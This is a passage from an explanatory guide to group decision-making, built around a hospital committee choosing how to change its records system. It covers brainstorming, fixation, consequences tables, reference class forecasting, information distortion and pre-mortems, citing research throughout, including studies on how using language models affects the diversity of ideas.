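Most of these plans are strong in one respect and weak in another. Running two systems takes a lot of staff time, and a paid extension costs money. These weaknesses don't matter yet, because the committee is still coming up with options and can improve the plans later.

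### Write separately, then talk

The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming in the 1950s and claimed that groups following his rules would have more and better ideas. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas, pooled 20 studies that compared such groups with the same number of people working alone. The groups generally produced fewer and poorer ideas, and the loss was greater in larger groups.

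Groups seem to produce fewer ideas than people working alone mainly because only one person can speak at a time. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) tested several explanations in four experiments. Fear of judgment made individuals list fewer ideas, but it explained little of the gap between groups and individuals. Most of the gap came from having to wait for others to speak, known as production blocking. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (Osten, 1992) studied 171 students in groups of three, and groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas.

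If the hospital's committee has eight members and talks for half an hour, each member gets less than four minutes to speak on average and spends the rest listening to ideas about weekends. Ten minutes of silent writing gives each member the full ten minutes to work on their own ideas, and keeps the first speaker from setting the direction for everyone else.

It also matters who writes the alternatives. Maier describes how supervisors in the telephone industry decided who should get a new truck. They weighed the drivers' needs carefully and gave the truck to one person, and the others complained that this was unfair. When the crews decided for themselves, they always arranged a chain of exchanges that the supervisors had never thought of. One driver got the new truck, another got the first driver's old one, and so on, so several people ended up better off. The hospital's committee should therefore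 also ask a ward sister, a pharmacist and somebody from a hospital that has already changed systems to write lists.

The members then have to combine their lists without letting the loudest person decide. One way is the stepladder technique, in which two people discuss the problem, a third joins them and presents their own solution before hearing what the pair thinks, and then a fourth does the same. In *Extending the stepladder technique* (Rogelberg and O'Connor, 1998), groups of four ranked 12 items from a crashed aeroplane by their value for surviving in winter. Stepladder groups produced significantly better rankings than groups that worked together from the start. Because the groups ranked a fixed list rather than inventing plans, this evidence bears more on how to pool what people have written than on how to get them to write it.

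### Rule out the first plan and ask again

Maier reports experiments in which untrained leaders got their group to agree on a solution and then had to get a second one, which tended to be better. He thinks this happened because the leader, having won the argument the first time, stopped dominating the discussion. Another possible explanation is that the group had already used up its obvious idea.

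The chess masters, too, found the quick win once the familiar solution was impossible. A chair can similarly announce a restriction that rules out the preferred plan: "Suppose we can't move more than five wards in any one week. What would we do?" Chip and Dan Heath call this the vanishing options test. Unlike a general request for other ideas, it gives people a reason to look further.

Warning people about fixation is easier than ruling out the first plan, but less reliable. Neroni and Crilly (2020), in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*, review the conflicting results. Luchins told some of his water-jug solvers "don't be blind", which reduced fixation by about 55 per cent. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, gave people without design training an example with known faults, and those told to avoid the faults copied less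 from it. But similar instructions had failed with Jansson and Smith's designers. In another experiment, Smith and two co-workers told people that examples restrict creativity and asked them to try to resist this, but it made no difference.

The wording of the warning doesn't explain why warnings worked in some studies and failed in others. A vague warning worked in Luchins's study but failed in Smith's, and a specific one worked in Chrysikou and Weisberg's but failed in Jansson and Smith's. A chair who says "let's not get stuck on the weekend" may or may not help.

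Showing people that they have just been stuck seems to work better than teaching them about fixation. In the experiment by Neroni and Crilly, one group did water-jug puzzles and then saw whether they had missed the easier solution. A second group read a lesson about fixation and passed a quiz on it, and a third did ordinary arithmetic. All three groups then did a different kind of puzzle, tracing words through a grid of letters, where they could miss a short path by sticking to a practised long one. Of the people who had seen their own mistake, 72 per cent stuck to the long path, compared with 94 per cent after the lesson and 92 per cent after the arithmetic.

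Nearly three quarters of the people in the best group still missed the short path. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 168 people who signed up, mostly or entirely because they hadn't completed the tasks properly. The second puzzle came straight after the first. The result is a good reason not to rely on a lecture, but a committee would be unwise to spend a morning on water-jug puzzles.

*Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 12 teams of master's students. Teams that learned about fixation copied fewer features of an example. Teams that used a creativity method called Bad Ideas had fewer ideas, and a larger share of those ideas showed fixation. With only 12 teams, neither finding is firm, but the second suggests that a creativity exercise can make results worse.

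Taking a break helps a little. Sio and Ormerod pooled 117 studies in a 2009 meta-analysis, *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, and found that people who set a problem aside and came back to it did better than people who worked straight through, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. The benefit was larger for tasks with many possible answers, such as listing ideas. For the committee, this means holding the second round of writing the next day, which uses very little of its nine months.

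### Ask a language model late

A language model such as ChatGPT can add fifty plans to a short list in a minute. Controlled studies suggest that using one improves individual ideas but makes the set of ideas less varied.

Lee and Chung reported in 2024 that people who used ChatGPT for everyday creative tasks came up with ideas that were more creative than those of people who worked unaided or searched the web. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed the data in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025) and found that the ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike. When asked to invent a toy using a fan and a brick, nine participants independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

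Someone working alone may reasonably accept a better idea that others have also had, but a committee that wants different plans needs its members' ideas to differ. If eight members each ask the same model, their eight lists may contain little more than one list would.

An AI model's suggestion can also become a new first plan. In a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, 60 people sketched ideas after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example and had fewer and less varied ideas. Kumar and colleagues tested 1,100 people in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025). People performed better while they had help from a language model, but could do worse than the others once they had to work without it.

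These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models can draw on far more information about how hospitals change their records systems, and they could well produce a kind of plan nobody on the committee has seen. But a more knowledgeable model is also more persuasive, so the committee could anchor on its fluent first answer just as it did on the weekend switch.

Members should therefore write their own lists before anyone consults the model, so that its ideas add to theirs. One person can then go through the objectives one at a time, asking the model for plans that serve only that objective, without mentioning the weekend switch. The results go on the board with everyone else's. The toy and sketching studies had nothing at stake, so this advice is an inference from them and from the research on brainstorming.

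### Merge near-copies and remove sham options

The hospital's committee has 17 entries on the board, six of which are weekends. To find entries that are the same plan, the members ask what would be most likely to make each one fail. For all six weekends the answer is a fault that appears on every ward at once, so they count as one option. "One floor at a time" and "one ward at a time" also merge, because both would run into trouble whenever a patient moves from a ward on the new system to a ward on the old one. Grouping the entries this way leaves four options.

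| Option | Objective that suggested it | What would most likely sink it |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty wards in one weekend | Low cost | A fault that reaches every ward at once |
| Ward by ward over twelve weeks | Few extra staff hours, and a way back | Drug orders lost when patients move between wards |
| Both systems in parallel for four weeks | Accurate orders and records | Staff too busy to enter every order twice |
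| A paid extension of support first, then ward by ward | Wards never on an unprotected system | The old supplier refuses or asks too much |

The second and fourth options overlap, because both move the wards one by one and both could lose orders when patients change wards. The committee lists them separately because a delay in the new system would affect them differently. The second option moves twenty wards in twelve weeks, or five every three weeks, and has to finish before support for the old system ends. The fourth extends that support, so a two-month delay would do little harm. The committee can find out whether the fourth option exists with one call to the old supplier.

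People put some sham alternatives on a list to make the favourite look good or to show that they considered something else. "Go back to paper for a year" is an obvious sham. A less obvious one is a sound idea in a form that nobody could accept. Suppose the head of information technology had written "ward by ward over two years". That plan would leave wards on an unsupported system for at least 15 months. The committee would quickly reject it and believe that it had considered moving in stages.

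The best single test of an option is to ask whether anyone on the committee would choose it if the weekend switch became impossible. If nobody would, the option is a sham or needs repair. It also helps to ask who would be willing to run it, and whether anyone has spent an hour working out what it involves. An option that is worse than the first plan on every objective is also suspect, because somebody who wanted it to succeed would usually have found at least one thing it does better. Before the committee drops an option that fails these tests, the chair should ask a member who doesn't favour the weekend switch to write the strongest version of that option.

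Most of the committee would like to cross out the option of running both systems in parallel. If each ward places 150 orders a day and a second entry takes one minute, four weeks of double entry would take 1,400 hours of staff time. But the chief pharmacist, who would have to deal with any lost orders, says she would choose the parallel run over the weekend switch and is willing to run it, so it stays on the list.

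## How to compare the alternatives in a table

The committee has four plans and no agreed way to choose between them. In 1772 Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on a simpler choice, whether to take a post with the Earl of Shelburne. Franklin replied that he knew too little to say what Priestley should do, but could explain how he made his own decisions. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and filled them in over three or four days as reasons came to him. Then he struck out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides. If one reason in favour seemed as strong as two against, he struck out all three. If he thought of nothing important to add in another day or two, he decided according to the reasons that remained.

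Waiting a few days helps because people rarely think of everything at one sitting, as the business students' missing objectives showed. Cancelling also means they don't have to weigh ten reasons at once. But Franklin's sheet covers only one proposal. If the committee filled one in for the weekend switch, "we could move the wards one at a time" would be at most a line in the column against, and nobody would work out what could go wrong with that plan.

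### One row for each plan, one column for each objective

A consequences table has a row for each plan and a column for each objective, so the hospital, with five objectives, needs five columns. Each cell holds the result the committee expects, as a quantity where possible.

| Plan | Chance of a serious failure | Extra staff hours | Planned cost | Time on an unprotected system if the work runs two months late | Wards to move back if the new system fails in the first week |
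|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty wards in one weekend | 20% | 9,000 | $4.0m | 1 month | 20 |
| Ward by ward over twelve weeks | 6% | 6,000 | $4.8m | Up to 2 months | 1 or 2 |
| Both systems in parallel for four weeks | 4% | 10,400 | $5.5m | 2 months | None |
| Paid extension, then ward by ward | 6% | 6,000 | $6.0m | None | 1 or 2 |

A serious failure here means losing or delaying enough drug orders to send wards back to paper. The weekend takes 9,000 extra hours because every ward needs more staff at once, and the parallel run adds another 1,400 hours of double entry. The planned costs already include pay for the extra hours, so adding it again later would count it twice.

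People usually fill in such a table row by row, starting with the plan they know best, so they already have an opinion of that plan when they reach the second row. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends naming the few things that matter before starting, rating each one separately on its own evidence, and discussing the overall choice only when all the ratings are visible. The exception is a fact that would end the discussion anyway, such as fraud in a company the board wants to buy. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman described the purpose as "basically to delay intuition".

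The hospital fills in its table one column at a time. The chief pharmacist estimates the chance of failure for all four plans, and the finance director estimates the cost of each, before either sees the other's figures. Nobody says which plan they prefer until the table is complete.

The evidence for this order comes from job interviews. After his failed forecasts in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time. In 1956 the simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the interviewers' overall impressions had. An overall impression formed after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Dozens of later studies also favour structured interviews. For business strategy, though, MIT Sloan Management Review gives only one example, a venture capital firm whose members say the method saves time and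 has led to some better investments. The firm will need years to measure the results.

### Trading one objective against another

No plan in the table is best in every column, so the committee has to decide how much of one thing to give up for another. Gregory, writing about environmental policy, blames a reluctance to face such trade-offs for the failure of many attempts to involve local people in managing risks. In *Even swaps*, Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa explain that trade-offs are hard mainly because each objective has its own units, not because there are so many trade-offs to make. People have to compare percentages with hours, or with descriptions that have no numbers.

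Their method is to imagine a change that makes two plans equal in one column, and to offset it with a change in another. For example, the parallel run has a 4 per cent chance of failure, and the ward-by-ward plan has a 6 per cent chance. If a failure costs $5 million, lowering the ward-by-ward plan's chance to 4 per cent is worth $0.1 million. The committee therefore imagines a ward-by-ward plan that costs $0.1 million more, or $4.9 million, and fails 4 per cent of the time, which it values exactly as much as the real one.

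Now the two plans have the same chance of failure, so the committee can ignore that column. Time on an unprotected system is nearly the same for both. The parallel run costs $0.6 million more and takes 4,400 more hours, but no ward would have to move back if the first week went badly. Given that trade-off, most members prefer the ward-by-ward plan. Comparing the ward-by-ward plan with the paid extension is even easier because they match in three columns, so the committee only has to decide whether protection against a late finish is worth $1.2 million.

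Many organisations use weights instead. They score each plan from 0 to 100 in every column, multiply each score by a weight for that objective, and add up the results. Each weight should reflect how much the difference between the worst and best plans in that column matters. The planned costs here run from $4.0 million to $6.0 million, so the weight on cost should reflect how much $2 million matters to the hospital. A common mistake is to set the weights by how important the objectives sound, for example by weighting patient safety above cost without checking how much the plans differ on each.

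People can also tilt the result, on purpose or by accident, by changing a column's range. If somebody adds a sham plan that costs $12 million, the cost column covers $8 million instead of $2 million, and the same difference in cost produces a quarter of the difference in scores. The cheap plans then lose most of their advantage unless the committee makes the weight on cost four times as large relative to the others. To avoid this, members can imagine a plan that is worst in every column and ask which column they would most like to raise from worst to best. That column gets a weight of 100, and the others get weights in proportion.

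Kahneman and his co-authors advise against explicit weights. They argue that executives reject them as mechanical and that a fixed formula can't account for how objectives affect one another. They would have the board look at the finished ratings and then judge. Decision analysts reply that the board is still weighting the objectives when it does this, but nobody can check the weights. When most of the columns can be converted into money, as the hospital's can, the committee can avoid part of the dispute by converting them first.

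### What the plans cost, and the break-even chance

The finance director estimates that a serious failure would cost $10 million if it hit all twenty wards at once, counting repairs, agency staff, cancelled operations and a sum for harm to patients. It would cost $5 million under any of the other plans, because staff would either catch it on the first few wards or still have the old system to fall back on. A plan's expected cost is its planned cost plus the chance of failure times the cost of failure.

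| Plan | Planned cost ($m) | Expected cost of failure ($m) | Expected total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.0 | 20% of 10 = 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Ward by ward | 4.8 | 6% of 5 = 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Parallel | 5.5 | 4% of 5 = 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Extension first | 1.2 + 4.8 | 6% of 5 = 0.3 | 6.3 |

The ward-by-ward plan comes out cheapest and the first plan third. But the totals depend on guesses, and the head of information technology could reasonably argue that a 20 per cent chance of serious failure is too high an estimate for the weekend switch. The committee can then work out how low that chance would have to be for the weekend switch to be cheapest. If the chance is p, the weekend switch costs 4.0 + 10p, which is less than the ward-by-ward total of 5.1 only when p is below 0.11, or 11 per cent.

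This break-even figure is more useful than the totals because the committee only has to judge whether the chance is above or below it, and evidence can help with that. Members who put the chance at 15 per cent and members who put it at 30 do not need to agree, since both estimates favour the ward-by-ward plan. Anyone who favours the weekend has to show that the chance is below the break-even figure. The committee can also see what a wrong choice would cost. Choosing ward by ward wastes $0.6 million if the true chance is 5 per cent, and choosing the weekend wastes $1.9 million if it is 30 per cent.

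The committee can check its other guesses the same way. If the chance of failure is 20 per cent, the weekend is cheaper only if a failure costs less than $5.5 million. The ward-by-ward plan remains cheaper than the weekend unless its own chance of failure rises from 6 per cent to more than 24. None of these thresholds is close to the committee's estimates, so an error in any single estimate is unlikely to change the decision.

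The paid extension looks like poor value here, but the totals leave out the risk of running an unprotected system. Suppose attacks during two months without security updates would cost the hospital $4 million on average. The extension would then pay for itself if the ward-by-ward plan had more than a 30 per cent chance of finishing two months after the updates end.

Expected totals also treat a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain moderate one. A failed weekend switch would cost $14.0 million in total, while a failed ward-by-ward switch would cost $9.8 million. A hospital that could not survive the larger bill should choose the weekend switch only if its chance of failure is well below 11 per cent.

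### Where the probabilities should come from

Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that people who estimate a plan's chance of failure by imagining what might go wrong are too optimistic about cost, time and risk, because they concentrate on the plan's details and neglect how similar projects turned out. They named this error the planning fallacy.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recounts an example from Kahneman's own work. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and the members estimated that it would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had done from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had already known those figures when giving an estimate in the same range as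 everyone else's.

The remedy is reference class forecasting, which means predicting a project from the results of similar past ones. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, reported its first practical use in transport planning (Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, tells the story). It has three steps:

1. Find a group of past projects similar to this one.
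2. Work out how their results were spread, for example how far each one went over budget.
3. Use that spread to adjust the estimate for the new project.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway that its promoters expect to cost £4 billion. Planners who accept an even chance of going over budget should add 40 per cent, or £1.6 billion, based on how past rail projects turned out. Planners who want only a 10 per cent chance of going over should add £2.7 billion.

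*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into an over-budget dam, suggests that 20 to 30 past projects are enough to start with. The UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, which assessed similar advice, agrees that the method suits the early stages of a project but calls for better statistical support for that number.

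Suppose the committee finds 25 hospitals that changed systems in one weekend, and five of them had a serious failure. That gives the 20 per cent in the table, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 39 per cent. Suppose also that two of 33 hospitals that moved ward by ward had a serious failure, which gives 6 per cent, with an interval of about 2 to 20. These intervals are wide, but the committee only needs to know whether the chance of a serious failure in a weekend change is below 11 per cent, and only a small part of the interval for a weekend change is that low. The hospitals that chose a weekend may also have differed from the others in size or preparation, so the committee should ask about that before it trusts the comparison.

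*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that the method was mostly more accurate than conventional estimates, especially early in a project. In a Turkish study of 420 public buildings, it did best before the design was complete, while simple statistical models did better afterwards. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from it because its ordinary estimates were already good. Limiting the class to more similar projects can make forecasts more accurate, but it leaves fewer projects to learn from.

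Most such studies apply the method to finished projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked instead at real forecasts. The UK government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. Before that, large public projects ran over budget by 38 per cent on average, while the 39 later transport projects that Park studied ran over by 5 per cent. Budgets meant to have a 50 per cent chance of being enough were enough 62 per cent of the time. In the United States, which used another method, budgets meant to have a 70 per cent chance of being enough were enough for only 53 per cent of 68 projects.

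Those results are encouraging but easy to overrate. The earlier British figure came from a separate study covering many kinds of public project. Park counted only finished projects, and only cost increases after the design was complete. A larger budget also reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same. Individual forecasts were still far off, with the British projects ranging from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over, a wider spread than the American ones. The method seems to correct the average much better than it predicts any single project.

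It can also make people turn down good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, in which forecasts of this kind would have stopped some that lost money but also some that were worth building, with no overall gain. Peter Love and other critics don't accept that optimism is the main cause of overruns and put more blame on complexity and honest error. This disagreement matters less for the hospital, because past results are informative whatever caused them.

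Deliberate understatement is harder to deal with. According to Park, Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would help much where promoters understate costs to get approval, while Kahneman thought it would if an independent body did the checking. So somebody other than the head of information technology should choose which hospitals count as similar.

The committee can also use past projects to check the cost column. Cantarelli and colleagues cite research in which information technology projects ran 73 per cent over budget on average. If the committee raises all its planned costs for the switch by that much, but not the price of the extension, ward by ward costs $8.6 million and the weekend $8.9 million. The weekend's break-even chance rises from 11 to 17 per cent. Ward by ward is still the better option, though by a smaller margin, and the hospital needs a much bigger budget than it planned.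 Even that budget may be too small, because the plan that looks best in a comparison tends to have estimates that are too optimistic.

### How a first plan distorts the table

A committee that already likes the weekend switch can fill in the whole table honestly and still get the answer it started with. This can happen in three ways.

Once people lean towards an option, they interpret new information in its favour, an effect called information distortion. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) found that this happened even when people began with no preference, because they developed one as they read. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) extended the research to people judging only one proposal, which is how most first plans reach a committee.

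The effect can be large. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews two decades of experiments. When researchers changed only the order of the information, so that different options took the early lead, the share of people choosing an option typically moved by 20 to 30 percentage points. People deciding whether to evacuate after a warning about a dam distorted the stated probabilities to favour the choice they preferred, so giving people precise numbers does not prevent the effect. In another study, two flats had identical interiors, but people rated the interior more highly in the flat they preferred.

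*Choosing an inferior alternative*, a 2006 article by Russo and two co-workers, describes an experiment in which people chose between two restaurants and, two weeks later, faced the same choice in disguise. The second time, the researchers put first the information that most favoured the restaurant each person had liked less. According to Perfors in *Making bad choices, again*, 61 per cent now chose that restaurant, and even after hearing about the effect they tended to doubt that it had happened to them. But 41 per cent also switched when the order favoured neither restaurant, so tastes in restaurants are evidently not very stable, and the order accounts for only about 20 points.

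A committee member who favours the weekend may hear that five of 25 hospitals had a serious failure and decide that those five were badly run, then hear that two of 33 failed and decide that the other 31 were lucky. Telling people to be fair doesn't reliably stop this. Mock jurors distorted evidence even after warnings from the judge, according to *Diverging Decisions?*, and paying people for accuracy hasn't worked either. In one experiment, it did help to have people study the features of the options, and the levels each feature could take, before they saw the choice. The committee can do the same by agreeing how bad a 5, 10 or 20 per cent chance of failure would be before anyone attaches those numbers to a plan. As a check, somebody at another hospital can rate the figures in each column with the names of the plans removed.

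DeKay adds that distortion may often do little harm. In simulations, a choice process that distorts evidence to favor the leading option came close to the rational choice in many situations. Relying on early information saves time when that information is good, but a first plan that a committee heard from one enthusiastic person is less likely to provide good information.

Choosing columns that suit the favourite plan also spoils the table. The head of information technology might suggest "simplicity", "a clean break" and "a short disruption", which all favour a plan that is over quickly. People gather evidence with the same bias. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* reports that in a simulated epidemic, 17 crisis planners who had made a preliminary decision picked an average of 2.9 further sets of data that supported it and 1.8 that opposed it. The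 committee can check each column by asking whether it would be there if somebody had proposed the ward-by-ward plan first. It should also remove columns one at a time. If the weekend plan wins only when "a clean break" is in the table, members should explain what that column measures that cost and staff hours don't.

Finally, a table can make guesses look like measurements. "$5.1 million" seems exact, although it rests on two failures among 33 hospitals. With the confidence intervals above, the expected cost of the weekend ranges from $4.9 million to $7.9 million, and the cost of ward by ward from $4.9 million to $5.8 million. Writing the range beside each total shows whether the ranking holds. The weekend might match ward by ward at best and could cost far more, so ward by ward stays ahead. But the $0.3 million gap between the weekend and the parallel run is too small for the committee to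 rank those two on it. The committee may have to change the figures again after imagining that its chosen plan has failed.

### Whether explicit comparison helps

Trials of complete consequences tables on organisations' decisions are hard to find. The best evidence comes from medicine, where patients often use decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or web pages that set out the options with their benefits and harms and help people work out what matters to them. The latest review of these aids by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 people and 71 decisions.

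In Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, people who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options than people who had usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to understand the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, so if 30 patients in 100 did that without an aid, about 52 would with one. The reviewers are sure of the gain in knowledge but only moderately sure of the match with values, because just 21 of the 209 studies measured that match. Using an aid during a consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer.

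Patients who used decision aids regretted their decisions no less than other patients did. That is disappointing, though regret depends partly on luck. The larger problem for the hospital is that experts prepare these aids from good research, while the committee must fill in its own table. The trials also don't show how much of the benefit came from laying the options side by side and how much came from better information.

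Some psychologists have argued that analysis makes choices worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was just 0.11 for students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Wilson and Schooler thought people gave too much weight to whatever was easy to put into words.

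In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and co-workers described four imaginary cars to people, with a dozen facts about each. They found that people who then solved word puzzles for a few minutes chose the best car more often than people who spent the time thinking about the choice. They concluded that unconscious thought handles complicated choices better than conscious thought.

In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and co-workers repeated the car experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for the distracted group. When they pooled the earlier studies, they found the effect only in small ones, as we would expect if researchers had mostly published positive results that arose by chance. Wilson and Schooler's finding held up better, but not for every kind of judgment. John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but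 better at estimating the length of the Amazon.

Choosing how to change a records system is much more like estimating the river than tasting jam. Nobody can judge a ward-by-ward switch by taste, and the decision depends on costs and failure rates, which people handle badly in their heads. The students in the jam study also had to invent reasons on the spot, while the committee has spent days finding out what to put in its table.

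The jam study does suggest that unease can still be useful once the table is full. If the chief pharmacist is still uneasy about moving ward by ward after seeing the totals, the table may lack something she knows but hasn't put into words. The chair can ask her what would have to change for her to be comfortable. She might answer that patients change wards most often at weekends, when the pharmacy has half its staff. The committee can then add a column for weekend transfers and fill it in for all four plans.

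## How to run a pre-mortem, and what it achieves

The ward-by-ward plan has the lowest expected cost in the hospital's table, but the table includes only failures that people had already thought of. A pre-mortem is an exercise for finding others. A leader asks the people who know the plan to imagine that it has failed and write down why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who interviewed the fire commanders, devised the exercise more than thirty years ago.

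Klein thinks people often see what is wrong with a plan and keep quiet about it. McDermott (2023), of the American research organisation MITRE, watched him demonstrate this at a class in 2022. He gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody offered any. Then he asked who had silently questioned it, and hands went up. Several people had noticed things that could have made the class hard to follow. Someone who points out a flaw in an ordinary meeting risks looking disloyal, and a pre-mortem reduces that risk by making it everyone's job to find flaws.

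### Five steps

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives this procedure:

1. Somebody briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. The project manager reads out one reason. Each person in turn adds a different one, and they keep going round until all the reasons are on a shared list.
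5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. During the pre-mortem, a member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team put it in, and Klein reports that the project went on to be highly successful. At a large company, an executive explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project by saying that interest had waned after the chief executive retired, which few people would volunteer at an ordinary planning meeting.

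EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from the contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, recommends extending the briefing past the launch date to the first period of operation, because some faults only cripple a project then. For the hospital, that means imagining the months after the last ward has changed over, when emergency waiting times may still be high.

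The announcement can be theatrical. In the US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of the version in Klein's 2003 book, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. The ball doesn't show the cause, so the team has to supply it.

Writing in silence helps here for the same reasons it helped when the committee listed alternatives. EFCOG forbids talking while people write and suggests moving on once fewer than a fifth of them are still writing. McDermott advises asking for reasons more specific than "budget, time, or management".

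The leader shouldn't insist on a long list from each person, though. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure before an exam. Listing twelve ways to fail was hard, and it had the same effect as listing three ways to succeed. People seem to treat the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely.

How long all this takes depends on whose version the team uses.

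| Version | Time for writing reasons | Whole exercise |
|---|---|---|
| McDermott, after Klein's 2022 class | 2 minutes | Under 30 minutes |
| National Weather Service, after Klein's 2003 book | 3 minutes | About an hour, then a second meeting |
| EFCOG, from practice at a nuclear site | Up to 20 minutes | About 3 hours, including remedies |

Nobody seems to have tested which length works best. A committee facing a decision worth millions can justify the three-hour version, but a team that would otherwise skip the exercise should do the short one.

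### Who should attend, and when

EFCOG recommends inviting the project team to the pre-mortem, including a specialist from each area of the work, along with outsiders who have an important stake in the result. It also suggests a "wild card", a person with broad experience and no connection to the project, who is more likely to question what the team takes for granted.

Koller and Lovallo, a consultant and a professor of strategy, say that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. This seems to conflict with Klein's version, in which the project manager reads out the first reason. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* also describes a technology company where the leader of an aviation project ran the exercise and went first, to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. The two kinds of advice are compatible if someone neutral runs the session and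 the person in charge of the plan reads first. A head of information technology who admits to a serious worry makes it easier for a junior nurse to do the same.

Koller and Lovallo also say that a pre-mortem comes after the decision to go ahead and isn't meant to change it. Once nobody is arguing about whether to do the project, people can list its weaknesses without seeming to attack it. But a hospital that waits until it has signed the contract can't use what it learns to choose a different plan. EFCOG advises holding the exercise when people know enough about the plan to criticise it but have not committed to steps they can't reverse, which fits a high-stakes decision better. For the hospital committee, the right time is after it has picked a favourite from the table and before anyone signs.

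A pre-mortem probably won't make people drop the plan they already favour. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes Kahneman's guess that people who run a pre-mortem on a plan they are about to adopt will usually improve the plan without abandoning it.

### From a list to changes in the plan

Listing risks has no effect until someone changes the plan. At the sites EFCOG describes, the team writes each risk on a large sheet on the wall, leaving room underneath. Once all the risks are up, the members stop working alone and together add ways of handling each one, in a different colour. Each person then puts a sticker on each of the three risks that worry them most. The National Weather Service summary advises dealing with the worst two or three immediately, holding another meeting for the rest, and reviewing the list every three or four months.

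McDermott adds a step in which everyone spends two minutes writing down what they personally can do to make the failure less likely.

Some reasons people give in a pre-mortem are too vague to act on. *Pre-Mortem Analysis* (Armbruster, Moran and Shirley, 2014) reproduces a list of about thirty entries that a public health council in Kansas drew up after winning a grant to train its workforce. The council could guard against one entry, "Bad hire for workforce specialist", by checking references carefully, but another, "Lack of foresight", doesn't suggest anything to do. When someone reads out an entry like that, the leader can ask what exactly went wrong, on what day, and who noticed.

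### Where the 30 per cent came from

According to Klein's 2007 article, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in research published in 1989 that people get 30 per cent better at correctly naming the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened. Armbruster and colleagues repeat Klein's sentence word for word. EFCOG changes the claim, saying that people can identify up to 30 per cent more risks.

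Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 study gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined it was certain to have happened, but that the researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were. To count correct reasons, they would have had to wait for each event and establish what caused it. A committee that would normally think of ten reasons for failure might think of thirteen in a pre-mortem, and the extra three could include the one that matters or add nothing useful.

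The study also separated two things that a pre-mortem combines. One is temporal perspective, or whether people look forward to an event or back on it. The other is certainty, or whether they hear that it has happened or only that it may. Applied to the hospital, the four combinations would look like this:

| | Uncertain | Certain |
|---|---|---|
| Looking forward | The switch may fail next spring. Why might it? | The switch will fail next spring. Why will it? |
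| Looking back | The switch took place last spring and may have failed. Why might it have? | The switch failed last spring. Why did it? |

The 1989 experiment tested both certainty and time direction, and certainty made a large difference. People's explanations of events presented as certain were longer and relied more on specific episodes. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) gives some reason to think direction could matter, since it suggests that people picture future events as more typical, and so less particular, than past ones.

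So the leader can leave out the crystal ball and the trip into the future, but needs to say that the plan failed. The question in the left-hand column, "What could go wrong?", omits that statement, which is the part that worked.

### What a pre-mortem does to confidence

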